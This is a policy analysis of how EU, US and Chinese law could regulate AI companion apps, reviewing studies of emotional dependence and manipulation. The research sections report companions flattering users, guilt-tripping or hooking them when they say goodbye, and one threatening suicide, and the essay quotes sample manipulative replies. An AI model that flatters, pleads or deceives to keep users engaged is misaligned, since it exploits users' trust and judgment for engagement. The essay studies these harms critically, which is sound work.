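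Dependence also builds slowly, through exchanges that look harmless. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message is objectionable, but after some months the child may rely on the companion at the expense of other people. Adults can also become dependent gradually. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a European Policy Centre paper, Goutbeek (2026) writes that many people who come to treat a chatbot as a therapist or partner began by using it for ordinary tasks. A regulator who has to identify a distorted decision may therefore struggle to find one.

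A harm threshold also leads to disputes about each user's history. If someone became depressed after a year with a companion, the company can point to her divorce, her job or an earlier illness, and it may be right. Goutbeek adds that the conversations are private and the harm is uneven. He also says that studying these harms in a clinical setting would legally make the chatbot a medical device, which blocks much of the research regulators need.

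He proposes a duty of care for AI used in emotionally sensitive settings, limits on advertising there, and independent assessments modelled on Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. Testers can learn how a car protects its passengers without waiting for an accident. The comparison makes the proposal look slightly more workable than it is, because crash dummies measure injury fairly well and there is no equivalent for measuring loneliness.

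The European Commission has moved some way towards this view without changing Article 5. *The Commission reviewed its AI list* (Smith, 2026) reports that in May 2026, in its first review of the ban, the Commission found no need for amendments yet but marked self-help therapy chatbots for monitoring. The same month, Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, noted that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions. By mid-November the Commission had proposed two laws that would regulate design directly. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes them as the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

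### State laws and China's rules

California and New York already regulate AI companions whether or not they have caused serious harm, and China's rules on human-like AI interaction have applied since 15 July 2026. The last column below gives the terms of the draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China published for comment in December 2025.

| | California, SB 243 | New York, companion law | China, December 2025 draft |
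|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Operating a companion chatbot | Operating an AI companion | Offering AI that simulates human personality and interacts emotionally |
| Duty | Disclose that it is AI if users could be misled; keep a protocol for suicidal users; for minors, give break reminders every three hours and limit sexual content | Keep a protocol for suicidal users; remind users that it is not human at the start and every three hours | Don't make dependence a design goal; watch for signs of it; suggest a break after two hours; let users leave easily |
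| Who is protected | All users, with extra duties towards known minors | All users | All users, with extra duties towards minors and older people |
| Remedy | Private lawsuits for an injunction and damages | Penalties sought by the attorney general | Orders to correct the service, or suspension |

A Californian who sues must show that the violation injured her, but not that the injury was serious. She can recover the greater of her actual losses or $1,000 per violation. Her case would still depend on a missing disclosure or protocol, because the statute doesn't forbid a company to tune its companion for longer sessions. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps against rewarding users unpredictably or encouraging more engagement, but the legislature removed that clause before passing the bill.

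The reminders are a weak substitute. The invented app's users average 55 minutes a day, so most would never reach a three-hour reminder, and many people could become very attached to a companion in half-hour sessions.

The Chinese draft deals with dependence much more directly. It prohibits providers from aiming to replace users' social lives, control them psychologically or make them addicted. A company could answer that it aimed only for longer sessions, so this rule may depend on how the company describes its goals. The rule on leaving is easier to enforce because it requires a provider to stop when a user asks. However, a provider that has to detect dependence must analyse its users' emotional state, and some people would not want a chatbot company, or the authorities who supervise it, to do that.

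New Jersey, like California, has recently enacted legislation to protect children from the dangers of chatbots and companions, according to Legal 500's *Smiling Faces And Safer Online Spaces* (2026).

### The Italian fine

Italy's data protection authority has shown that a regulator can act against an AI companion without proving manipulation. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, Replika's maker, to stop processing Italian users' data, and on 10 April 2025 it fined the company €5 million for poor age checks and other data-protection failings. The authority didn't need to find that Replika had distorted anyone's behaviour or that anyone had become dependent on it, and it could test the age check by opening an account.

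That makes data protection a quick way to stop a service, though the fine took another two years. But it does little about attachment, since Luka could have corrected every failing identified in the decision without making the companion any less clingy. Zarkos (2026), in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, also warns against using the case as evidence that relational chatbots harm children's development, a question the authority did not have to settle.

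### From unfair practices to addictive design

EU consumer law doesn't require significant harm either. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. A regulator who could prove that an AI companion's pleading kept users on an app against their better judgement wouldn't also have to prove that the users became ill.

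The term "economic behaviour" is difficult to apply to companions because it suggests buying something, whereas a user may only be staying up late. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, say that interpretation of the Directive has already moved towards treating continued use of a service as a "transactional decision". Authorities must still assess practices case by case. In a report produced with Sciences Po students who tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI, BEUC found the Directive promising but of limited practical use against designs that cause dependency.

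The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the Directive. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Act is a regulation, so it would apply directly in every member state, starting 12 months after it enters into force. Parliament and the member states can still change the proposal. It would write the broader meaning of "transactional decision" into the law and prohibit interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers.

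Article 17 is the provision on addictive design. Traders would have to let adults switch off four kinds of feature, which Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) lists:

- automatic play, or content that continues without regular breaks
- notifications unconnected to the consumer's own activity
- rewards for engaging at set times or more often
- features that simulate interpersonal relations.

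The last item extends the proposal beyond endless scrolling to what the companion says in conversation. A companion that says it missed the user is simulating a relationship, whether the message appears in a notification or during a chat.

The duty would apply where the company intended the design to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or could reasonably have foreseen that it would. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* notes that the proposal defines neither kind of use, but expects a company's own data to settle many cases. A company that tested and refined a feature to increase time spent can hardly call the effect unforeseeable. A breach would be unfair in itself, so an authority wouldn't have to show that it distorted anyone's decision. According to Legal 500, a court or regulator could also require a company to produce evidence of how a practice works and how it affects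 consumers, and could hold a refusal against it. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

It is less clear how much of this would apply to companion apps. Legal 500 says that traders covered by the separate KIDS Act proposal, including companion providers, fall outside Article 17. National Law Review describes a narrower exemption, under which the KIDS Act replaces the Digital Fairness Act only where both regulate the same matter, such as addictive design for minors. The narrower reading is more plausible because the KIDS Act protects only minors, and a complete exemption would leave adults without an off-switch on the products that simulate relationships most.

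The proposal also rewrites the definition of a vulnerable consumer to include people affected by a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair their judgement. This might cover recent bereavement but probably not ordinary loneliness, although *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) includes loneliness among the situations that change how people respond to commercial pressure.

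### What the KIDS Act would require of companions

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, defines companions as systems designed for sustained, personalised interaction that simulates or facilitates a social, emotional or interpersonal relationship, according to Mondaq's *The EU's KIDS Act*. The proposal's duties for companions would also apply to general conversational chatbots that minors can use. National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act* notes that bots limited to specialised jobs, such as customer service, would not count as general chatbots, and that fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

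Article 14 contains the main duties. Zarkos describes them as follows:

- Providers must avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate interpersonal relations where these are likely to create emotional dependencies.
- By default, the system must not carry information from a minor's earlier conversations into later ones, with some exceptions.
- Providers must test for risks to minors' health, development and emotional well-being before launch, and monitor for harm afterwards. Micro and small firms are exempt from the monitoring.
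- Children under 13 may have access only through tools that a guardian controls.
- A social network, video-sharing service or game that contains a companion must not switch it on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

"System behaviours" include what a chatbot says, so these rules cover conversation as well as buttons and menus. They apply before anyone has shown harm, and a regulator would not have to prove the manipulative technique or distorted behaviour that Article 5 of the AI Act requires.

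Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, as Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reported in French. The act's text is less restrictive than that. Zarkos reads it as allowing human-like features, an emotional tone and even a feeling of closeness, as long as they are unlikely to create dependency.

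The proposal largely leaves the regulator to decide what counts as likely and what counts as dependency. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 leave similar uncertainty about "unhealthy attachment". The KIDS Act would therefore replace the dispute over whether a child was seriously harmed with a narrower one over whether the design tends to make children dependent. This would help the regulator, since a design's tendencies are easier to test than a child's illness. Zarkos cites an experiment with 284 pairs of adolescents and parents that compared matched chatbot replies written in a relational or a more transparent style. The adolescents rated the relational style higher for closeness and trust. This shows that a chatbot's wording affects immediate feelings, but not that it causes lasting dependence.

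### Off-switch or safer default

The Digital Fairness Act's off-switch has disappointed many people who otherwise support the proposal. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, compares it to cookie banners and fears that companies will hide the control among confusing settings until users give up. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn addictive features off by default for everyone. According to her account of its impact assessment, it rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

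Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted consumers to opt in to such features. The figure excludes respondents who opposed action, and people who answer consultations are not a random sample of the public, so it's weak evidence of what most users want. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that, in the European Parliament, the Social Democrats want addictive features to start only with explicit consent, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak called the opt-out a "historic mistake".

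The critics have a good point about attachment. A user who feels guilty about leaving her companion is unlikely to switch off its affection in the settings. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive designs predictably follow from business models that depend on engagement. A company with such a model also has a strong incentive to make the setting hard to find.

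Yet a default of "off" makes less sense for a dedicated companion than for a video feed. Someone who downloads Replika wants a simulated relationship, and asking her to consent to one on the first screen would add little more than a click. Safer defaults would help more in general assistants, where people may become attached without having looked for a companion. They could also apply to individual features of a companion app, because a user who wants a virtual girlfriend hasn't necessarily asked for one that objects when he leaves to go to bed.

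### The invented app without a harm test

None of these rules would require anyone to establish whether the app caused the extra 500 cases of serious deterioration, but they would lead to very different results for its maker.

In California, the app could keep pleading with users who say goodbye, provided it had a protocol for suicidal users and didn't mislead people into thinking it was human. New York would also require reminders that it isn't human, but few users would stay long enough to see them more than once a day. Under the Chinese draft, the pleading would probably breach the rule on letting users leave.

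The Digital Fairness Act would expose the maker to more legal risk. The maker tuned the app on session length, so it would have difficulty denying that longer use was foreseeable, although a regulator might still have to argue that 55 minutes a day is excessive. If it is, users could switch off the simulated relationship, but few probably would, since most say they are glad of the extra time. A ban on the pleading itself would be more effective. Domínguez de Olazábal says the proposal's list of prohibited dark patterns includes repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. If continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, then ending a conversation arguably is too, and a companion that begs the user to stay every night repeatedly tries to reverse that decision. The legislators may have been thinking of subscription screens, though, so a court might not read the ban that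 broadly.

The KIDS Act covers systems that are accessible to minors. All the app's users are adults, and the maker would have to keep minors off the app for it to stay outside the Act.

### Over-breadth

A rule aimed at simulated relationships could restrict much ordinary helpfulness. Roeingh observes that a chatbot doesn't have to call itself a friend to feel like one, because consistently kind, agreeable and human-like answers may be enough. Mondaq advises any company with a consumer-facing assistant to assume the KIDS Act covers it. A cautious provider might respond by making its chatbot cold to every teenager, including those it was helping.

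Limiting the rules to dedicated companion apps wouldn't solve the problem. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* concludes that separating "AI companions" from other chatbots isn't meaningful for policy, because the risks come from their shared technology and design features. The British government seems to agree. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* describes the government's plan to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s on chatbots generally, which would require defining those functionalities rather than companions.

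Limiting a chatbot's memory is an example of a design rule that can go wrong. Memory makes a relationship feel continuous, so limiting it should weaken attachment, but a chatbot that forgets everything might also forget that a child talked about suicide the night before. The KIDS Act has an exception for safety, but to use it the provider must decide which disclosures to keep, and a child's account of being bullied or lonely could be relevant to both safety and attachment.

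Roeingh also objects that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training, where much of this behaviour originates. This gap is smaller than it seems, because a provider must avoid the prohibited behaviour however it arose. But a regulator who could inspect only the finished chatbot might miss a training signal that will bring the behaviour back in the next version.

### Age checks and parents

Rules that protect only minors need a way to identify them. SB 243's extra duties depend on the operator knowing a user's age, which gives operators a reason not to ask. The Digital Fairness Act would apply its rules for minors where a trader is reasonably certain that minors use the service. National Law Review warns that businesses could therefore be treated as knowing about children they have no way to identify, since the proposal neither requires nor provides for age verification.

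The KIDS Act would require more than a user's own statement of age. Michael Kyprianou & Co.'s *The EU KIDS Act* (2026) says that age checks must not allow anyone to identify, track or profile the user, and must rely on zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A provider would learn that someone is over a given age but not her name or date of birth. If this works as intended, it answers much of the privacy objection. Adults would still have to prove their age to an app in which they may discuss their marriage or their health, and some will not trust the assurance that nobody can link that proof to their conversations.

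The Commission has proposed a minimum age for social networks but not for companions, apart from the guardian controls for under-13s. In October 2025, a European Parliament committee had asked for an age limit of 16 for both, unless parents consent, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the American technology-policy think tank ITIF prefers parental controls to bans and sweeping age limits because families differ. It gives qualified praise to the CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026 to let parents customise their children's chatbot use. Such controls help only children whose parents use them.

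### Disclosures

Telling people they are talking to software is inexpensive and hard to object to, which helps explain why California and New York both require it. But it may do little about attachment. Goutbeek recalls that OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of withdrawing it because users who had formed emotional bonds with it protested. Those users already knew it was software, since they asked for it by its version number.

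A disclosure can still prevent deception, especially of children. Findings in the Youth AI Privacy Act, a bill in the US Congress, describe minors as particularly likely to believe they are talking to a real person.

### Conflict with federal policy

State companion laws may also face federal challenges. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and asked for a proposed federal law that would override many of them. The order exempted child-safety rules from that proposal. A companion law limited to minors is therefore less likely to be overridden than one that protects everyone, such as New York's.

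The federal bills also lean toward protecting minors. The CHAT Act, which Senator Jon Husted introduced in September 2025, would regulate the design and operation of companions, particularly those that minors can use. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the CHAT Act* describes the bill's main aim as shielding minors from explicit content and harmful behaviour. If Congress passed a similar law and also overrode state laws, children would gain a national rule, but adults could lose even the reminders that state laws require.

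## Are warmth and flattery manipulative techniques?

Article 5 of the AI Act may cover a companion's affection or praise, depending partly on whether these count as manipulation or lawful persuasion. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and two invented examples show where the disagreement matters. In the warm example, a user opens the app after work and the companion writes, "I missed you today. How was the interview?" In the flattering example, she says she was tired and skipped her sister's birthday dinner without telling anyone, then asks if that was wrong. The companion answers, "Not at all. You know how to look after yourself, and that's rare."

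### Four accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. Flattery fits this definition well, because it usually works only while the person takes it for an honest opinion. Warmth is harder to classify. The user can see the affection, but if the company kept the wording because it brought people back, that purpose is hidden. A shop assistant's smile has a commercial purpose too, though, so the definition would cover a lot of ordinary business if it didn't also require the reply to exploit a weakness such as loneliness.

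The philosopher Robert Noggle instead defines manipulation as trying to give someone a false belief, an unsuitable desire or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. The flattering reply encourages the user to believe that she treated her sister well. If the warm reply makes her feel guilty for leaving the software alone all day, the emotion is probably misplaced, but if she treats the companion as fiction, her fondness is no more mistaken than a reader's fondness for a character. Noggle judges these faults by the influencer's own standards, so a friend who sincerely thinks the user did nothing wrong isn't manipulating her by saying so. It is unclear whose standards apply to a chatbot, though its maker's seem the most plausible.

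Michael Klenk, also a philosopher, sees manipulation as a kind of carelessness. The manipulator wants a certain effect and doesn't care whether his method shows the other person good reasons for it. Chai's simplest labelling rule closely matches this description, since it counts a reply as a success if the user sends another message, whatever her reasons. Both replies would be manipulative if a company selected them that way, even if the user knew about it. The same words could be innocent if they came from a company that checks whether they help people. A regulator applying this account would therefore need to see how the company selects replies, not just the transcript. The account also seems too broad, since sound advice would count as manipulation if the company kept it only because it prolonged conversations.

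The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. The flattering reply looks manipulative by this definition, because the user asked for a judgment and got a reason to stop thinking about it. She has little to decide when she reads the greeting, so there is little reflection for it to bypass. "I missed you" would be more suspect at midnight, just after she had said she was going to bed. But "sufficiently" is open to interpretation, and declarations of affection between people rarely appeal to reflection either.

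The flattering reply is therefore manipulative, or close to it, on all four accounts, while whether the warm reply is manipulative depends on the user's beliefs, the timing or the company's methods. The accounts differ most on a plea such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" Most people would probably call the plea manipulative, but it is so open that it is hard to call it hidden influence. Guilt trips between people often work openly too, which is a serious problem for any definition that requires concealment.

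### Where the Commission draws the line

According to DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the European Commission's guidelines, lawful persuasion presents arguments or information in a way that "appeals to reason and emotions" but also explains the system's objectives and functioning. An emotional appeal is therefore acceptable in itself. Companion apps will find the explanation harder to provide, since few are likely to tell users that a message is affectionate because affection improves retention. The law firm Wiggin also lists the degree of transparency among the factors that separate lawful persuasion from manipulation.

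The Commission also considers whose interests the influence serves. Manipulation tends to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion can benefit both. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, cites a similar definition of a dark pattern as an interface that benefits the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, whatever the designer intended. This definition is easier to apply to a hidden charge than to an extra 15 minutes that the user enjoys and the company profits from, because the second case requires deciding whether the time was good for the user.

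Awareness matters too, because people resist an influence more easily when they recognise it. But the Commission doesn't require concealment, so an obvious guilt trip could meet its definition of manipulation but not Susser and colleagues'. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that the boundary between persuasion and manipulation applies to Article 5(1)(b) as well, so a company doesn't break that provision merely by persuading a child or another vulnerable person.

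### What happens when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports the main experiments on parting. It first examines whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations.

The researchers then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and said it was leaving, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two of them classified the replies.

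| App | Replies using at least one manipulative tactic |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app. Including it lowers the average to 31%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Others hinted at something the user would miss, pressed for an answer, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back.

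The abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells", but software wrote the user's side of every conversation. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so a character's script may explain some of the pleading. Chai has published its methods for maximising engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps included in the average. This is a reason not to infer engagement tuning from pleading, or pleading from engagement tuning, without seeing how a company trains its models.

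To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant chose and sent a farewell message, then received one of six replies at random and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

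| Reply to the farewell | Time stayed | Messages sent | Intent to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
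| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one, the most effective by 82 seconds. The reported increase of up to fourteenfold is accurate enough for messages, but it sounds larger than it is because the neutral group sent almost none.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five replies. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back. Three-quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One reassured the companion that it had been "more than enough". In another experiment, with 1,160 adults, the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

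One weakness of the comparison is that the neutral reply closed the conversation, while "one more thing" gave people something to respond to. De Freitas and colleagues didn't test a harmless open question, such as when the user would be back, so part of the effect may come from ordinary conversational habit. The participants were also paid strangers following an instruction to say goodbye, rather than attached users who wanted to go to sleep. No independent team appears to have replicated the results.

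For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions coaxed users into talking longer, claimed to need their care and begged for love, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The study shows that such pleas occur outside an audit, but not how common they are, because some participants had already posted about their experiences online.

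Users of the invented app spend 15 more minutes a day with it after the tuning, and these figures make it hard for a regulator to attribute that increase to goodbye messages alone. In the experiment, "Please don't leave, I need you!" added about 26 seconds. At that rate, a user would have to say goodbye about 35 times a day for the pleas to account for the whole increase, and even the curiosity hook would need 11 goodbyes. Attached users may respond much more strongly than strangers. If they don't, most of the extra time came from something else that the tuning changed.

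### What flattery does to people's judgment

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied flattery in advice about personal conflicts. The 11 AI models tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When Reddit users had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models still took that person's side in 51% of cases. Newer models may behave differently, but the experiments on people matter more here.

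Three experiments had a combined 2,405 American participants. In two, people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had found them at fault, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The figures below are differences between the flattering and critical versions on a seven-point scale.

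| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Half of the participants who had read flattering replies apologised or admitted fault in their letters to the other person, compared with three-quarters of the others. People still rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the flattering AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. The "dependence" in the title mostly refers to this willingness to return, which is much weaker than emotional dependence.

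The largest limitation is that the study compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, not a neutral one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the instructions for the live chat. One chatbot treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may therefore come from the criticism rather than the flattery, and it isn't surprising that people preferred the chatbot that didn't condemn them. The researchers left out neutral replies because readers often took them as mild approval. That is a fair reason, but the results probably still overstate how much flattery influences people compared with balanced advice.

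It is also harder to say that flattery misled people in the live chat, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, and someone who became more confident may have been right. The imagined disputes are therefore better evidence for Noggle's account, which requires a faulty belief, although even there the standard is the opinion of Reddit users. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, so they gave the user less to reflect on. This result more directly supports a charge of manipulation on Sunstein's account.

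In the first experiment, a friendly, human-like tone had no detectable effect on how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. The endorsement did change their judgment, and a company couldn't correct that by making its chatbot sound colder. However, the experiment tested only one warm reply to an imagined problem, so it doesn't show what months of affection do.

Flattery may meet Article 5's requirement of an impaired decision more easily than pleading does. If a chatbot's one-sided account of a quarrel persuades a user not to apologise, she has arguably made a less informed choice. When a chatbot pleads with a user to stay, and she remains for another minute while repeating that she is leaving, she seems to understand her situation well enough. But Article 5 also requires significant harm, and an unrepaired quarrel would rarely qualify.

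### Does it help to say "this is an AI"?

Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that nearly everyone who talks to a chatbot realises it is one, and that knowing this doesn't change how they respond. Cheng and colleagues' second experiment supports her second claim in the case of flattery. Participants who thought an AI had written a reply trusted it less and rated it lower than those who thought a person had written it, but it influenced their judgment just as much. Participants in the farewell experiment also knew they were talking to an AI, and many were still polite to it.

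A label removes one kind of deception, because an adult who knows she is talking to software can work out that it probably didn't miss her. The European Commission accepts, as DLA Piper notes, that visible labels make deepfakes less deceptive, but this applies only partly to companions. A label on a deepfake directly contradicts the implication that the event really happened, whereas "This is an AI" doesn't contradict "I missed you". If the companion keeps professing feelings, the user also hears that claim far more often than the correction.

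The label also leaves out why the companion is affectionate. A more relevant notice would tell users that the company selects replies that keep them talking. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of the farewell research, reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive a manipulative intention. This suggests that telling users about the motive might help more than telling them they are talking to a machine, although they could learn to ignore that notice too. Neither notice would remove the pressure of a plea, which can work even on someone with no false beliefs.

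### From friendly tone to guilt at parting

Some evaluations treat all these behaviours alike. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of how AI assistants behave, marks each reply yes or no for containing an uncalled-for engagement pattern. Cliffhangers and guilt about the user's absence count, and so does "I'm always here for you", unless the user asked for that kind of company. This is a sensible check for an assistant helping with a tax form, but users come to a companion partly for affection, so there it helps to distinguish these behaviours by degree.

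The table below lists the replies roughly from mildest to most forceful. No court has ruled on these replies, so the verdicts are judgments about likely outcomes. The Article 5 column covers only the technique, not distortion or harm.

| Reply | Manipulative on which accounts? | A banned technique under Article 5(1)(a)? | Unfair or deceptive under Section 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone: "How was the interview?" | Klenk's, if selected only for engagement | No | No |
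| Constant availability: "I'm always here for you" | Klenk's, on the same condition | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Professed feeling: "I missed you" | Klenk's; Noggle's if the user believes it; hidden influence if its purpose is concealed | Arguable, as deception | Weak case for deception |
| Unearned praise: "You did nothing wrong" | All four, if the company selected it for engagement | Plausible | Deceptive if the company promises honest advice |
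| Curiosity hook at parting: "One more thing" | Hidden influence, Klenk's and Sunstein's; Noggle's if there is nothing to tell | Plausible | Deceptive if the promise is false and affects a purchase |
| Guilt at parting: "Please don't leave, I need you" | Noggle's, Klenk's and Sunstein's | Probably | Possibly unfair, if it causes substantial injury |

The curiosity hook has the closest American precedent. Chen and Hiniker describe an FTC order against the dating company Match Group, which used "someone likes you" notices to draw people back or sell them subscriptions. A companion that promised a secret and then asked for payment, with no secret to reveal, would be similar. If the companion did have another story to tell, the hook would be closer to a television cliffhanger.

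Rules that don't depend on manipulation would cover different replies on the list. California's SB 243 prohibits none of them, China's draft would probably cover the last two, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act and KIDS Act could both cover the professed feelings.

A reply that makes users feel guilty for leaving is the easiest on the list to challenge, but companies may have little reason to defend it. It kept people for less time than any other tactic in the experiment and made many of them want to quit. The curiosity hook kept people more than twice as long without increasing their wish to leave the app. De Freitas told Karpas that people are bad at detecting this hook, though participants in his own study rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. They didn't seem to mind it much, so companies are unlikely to lose enough customers over it to stop using it.

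## Must manipulation be intended?

A companion can flatter or plead without anyone at the company having decided that it should. Whether Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act covers such a case depends on two phrases that seem to conflict. The word "purposefully" in "purposefully manipulative" suggests that someone must intend the manipulation, but the technique need only have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, so intent may not be required.

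### Purpose and effect in the AI Act

The first draft of the Act, from 2021, banned subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort someone's behaviour. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) reads those words as requiring intent. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a broader version, quoted in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). Parliament added purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques and, in the same sentence, extended the ban to techniques that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour. A court is therefore unlikely to treat either change as a drafting mistake.

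The phrases are compatible if "purposefully" describes the technique and "the objective, or the effect" describes what the technique does to people. If a designer writes pleas to keep users talking, the technique is purposeful, and the ban can apply even if the designer never meant to impair anyone's judgement. It is harder to decide whether the technique is purposeful when the AI companion produces a plea that nobody wrote.

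In its guidelines, the European Commission considers what a technique objectively aims to do, rather than what anyone was thinking. The objective may belong to the provider, the business using the system or the system itself, whose objectives can be implicit. The Commission distinguishes this objective from the product's official "intended purpose", since few companies would declare manipulation as a purpose. It also accepts that a system may learn to deceive simply because deception improves its performance.

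Two exceptions cover accidents. The first exempts "merely incidental" manipulation, but only if the company has taken suitable precautions. The second covers false statements that a model produces by mistake, particularly if the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health. A companion that gets the plot of a film wrong would probably qualify for the second exception, while one that people use for emotional support during depression has a weaker claim.

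### A rule about purpose or about carelessness?

Under the exception for incidental manipulation, two companions could send the same unplanned plea, and only the one whose maker took no precautions would count as "purposefully" manipulative. This is odd because carelessness may make a company blameworthy, but it doesn't make the manipulation purposeful.

The Commission's reading treats unplanned manipulation much like negligence, because the result depends on whether the company could have foreseen serious harm and took reasonable steps to prevent it. Unlike in a negligence case, though, an authority must show a manipulative technique and an impaired decision, so the prohibition wouldn't cover a companion that carelessly gave bad medical advice. The authority can also act before anyone is hurt, whereas a negligence claim for damages requires actual harm.

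Krook's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) calls the Act's reasoning circular because it treats foreseeable outcomes as intended by the developer. This criticism relies on a recital in Parliament's 2023 draft, and it is less convincing against the final wording on distortion, which makes intent unnecessary rather than presuming it. It is more convincing against the Commission's treatment of "purposefully", where a failure to take precautions partly substitutes for purpose.

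Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, suggest a way to keep purpose in the rule without having to show that a person intended the manipulation. They would infer intent from a system's behaviour, if the system can be understood as planning how its actions affect some objective. Manipulation would be purposeful if the system earns a reward by steering people in ways they are hardly aware of. It could then be called "incidental" if the reward doesn't depend on it. A developer could check this by retraining the companion without the suspect reward and seeing whether the pleas disappear. However, the test also requires concealment, which the Commission doesn't, so it might miss a plea made openly.

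Some judges may be uneasy about attributing an objective to software. Krook points out that courts and patent offices have refused to recognise AI systems as inventors, and that a court might likewise treat a chatbot as a mere tool. But Article 5 punishes the company, so a court could accept that training gave a product a manipulative function without deciding that the product has a mind.

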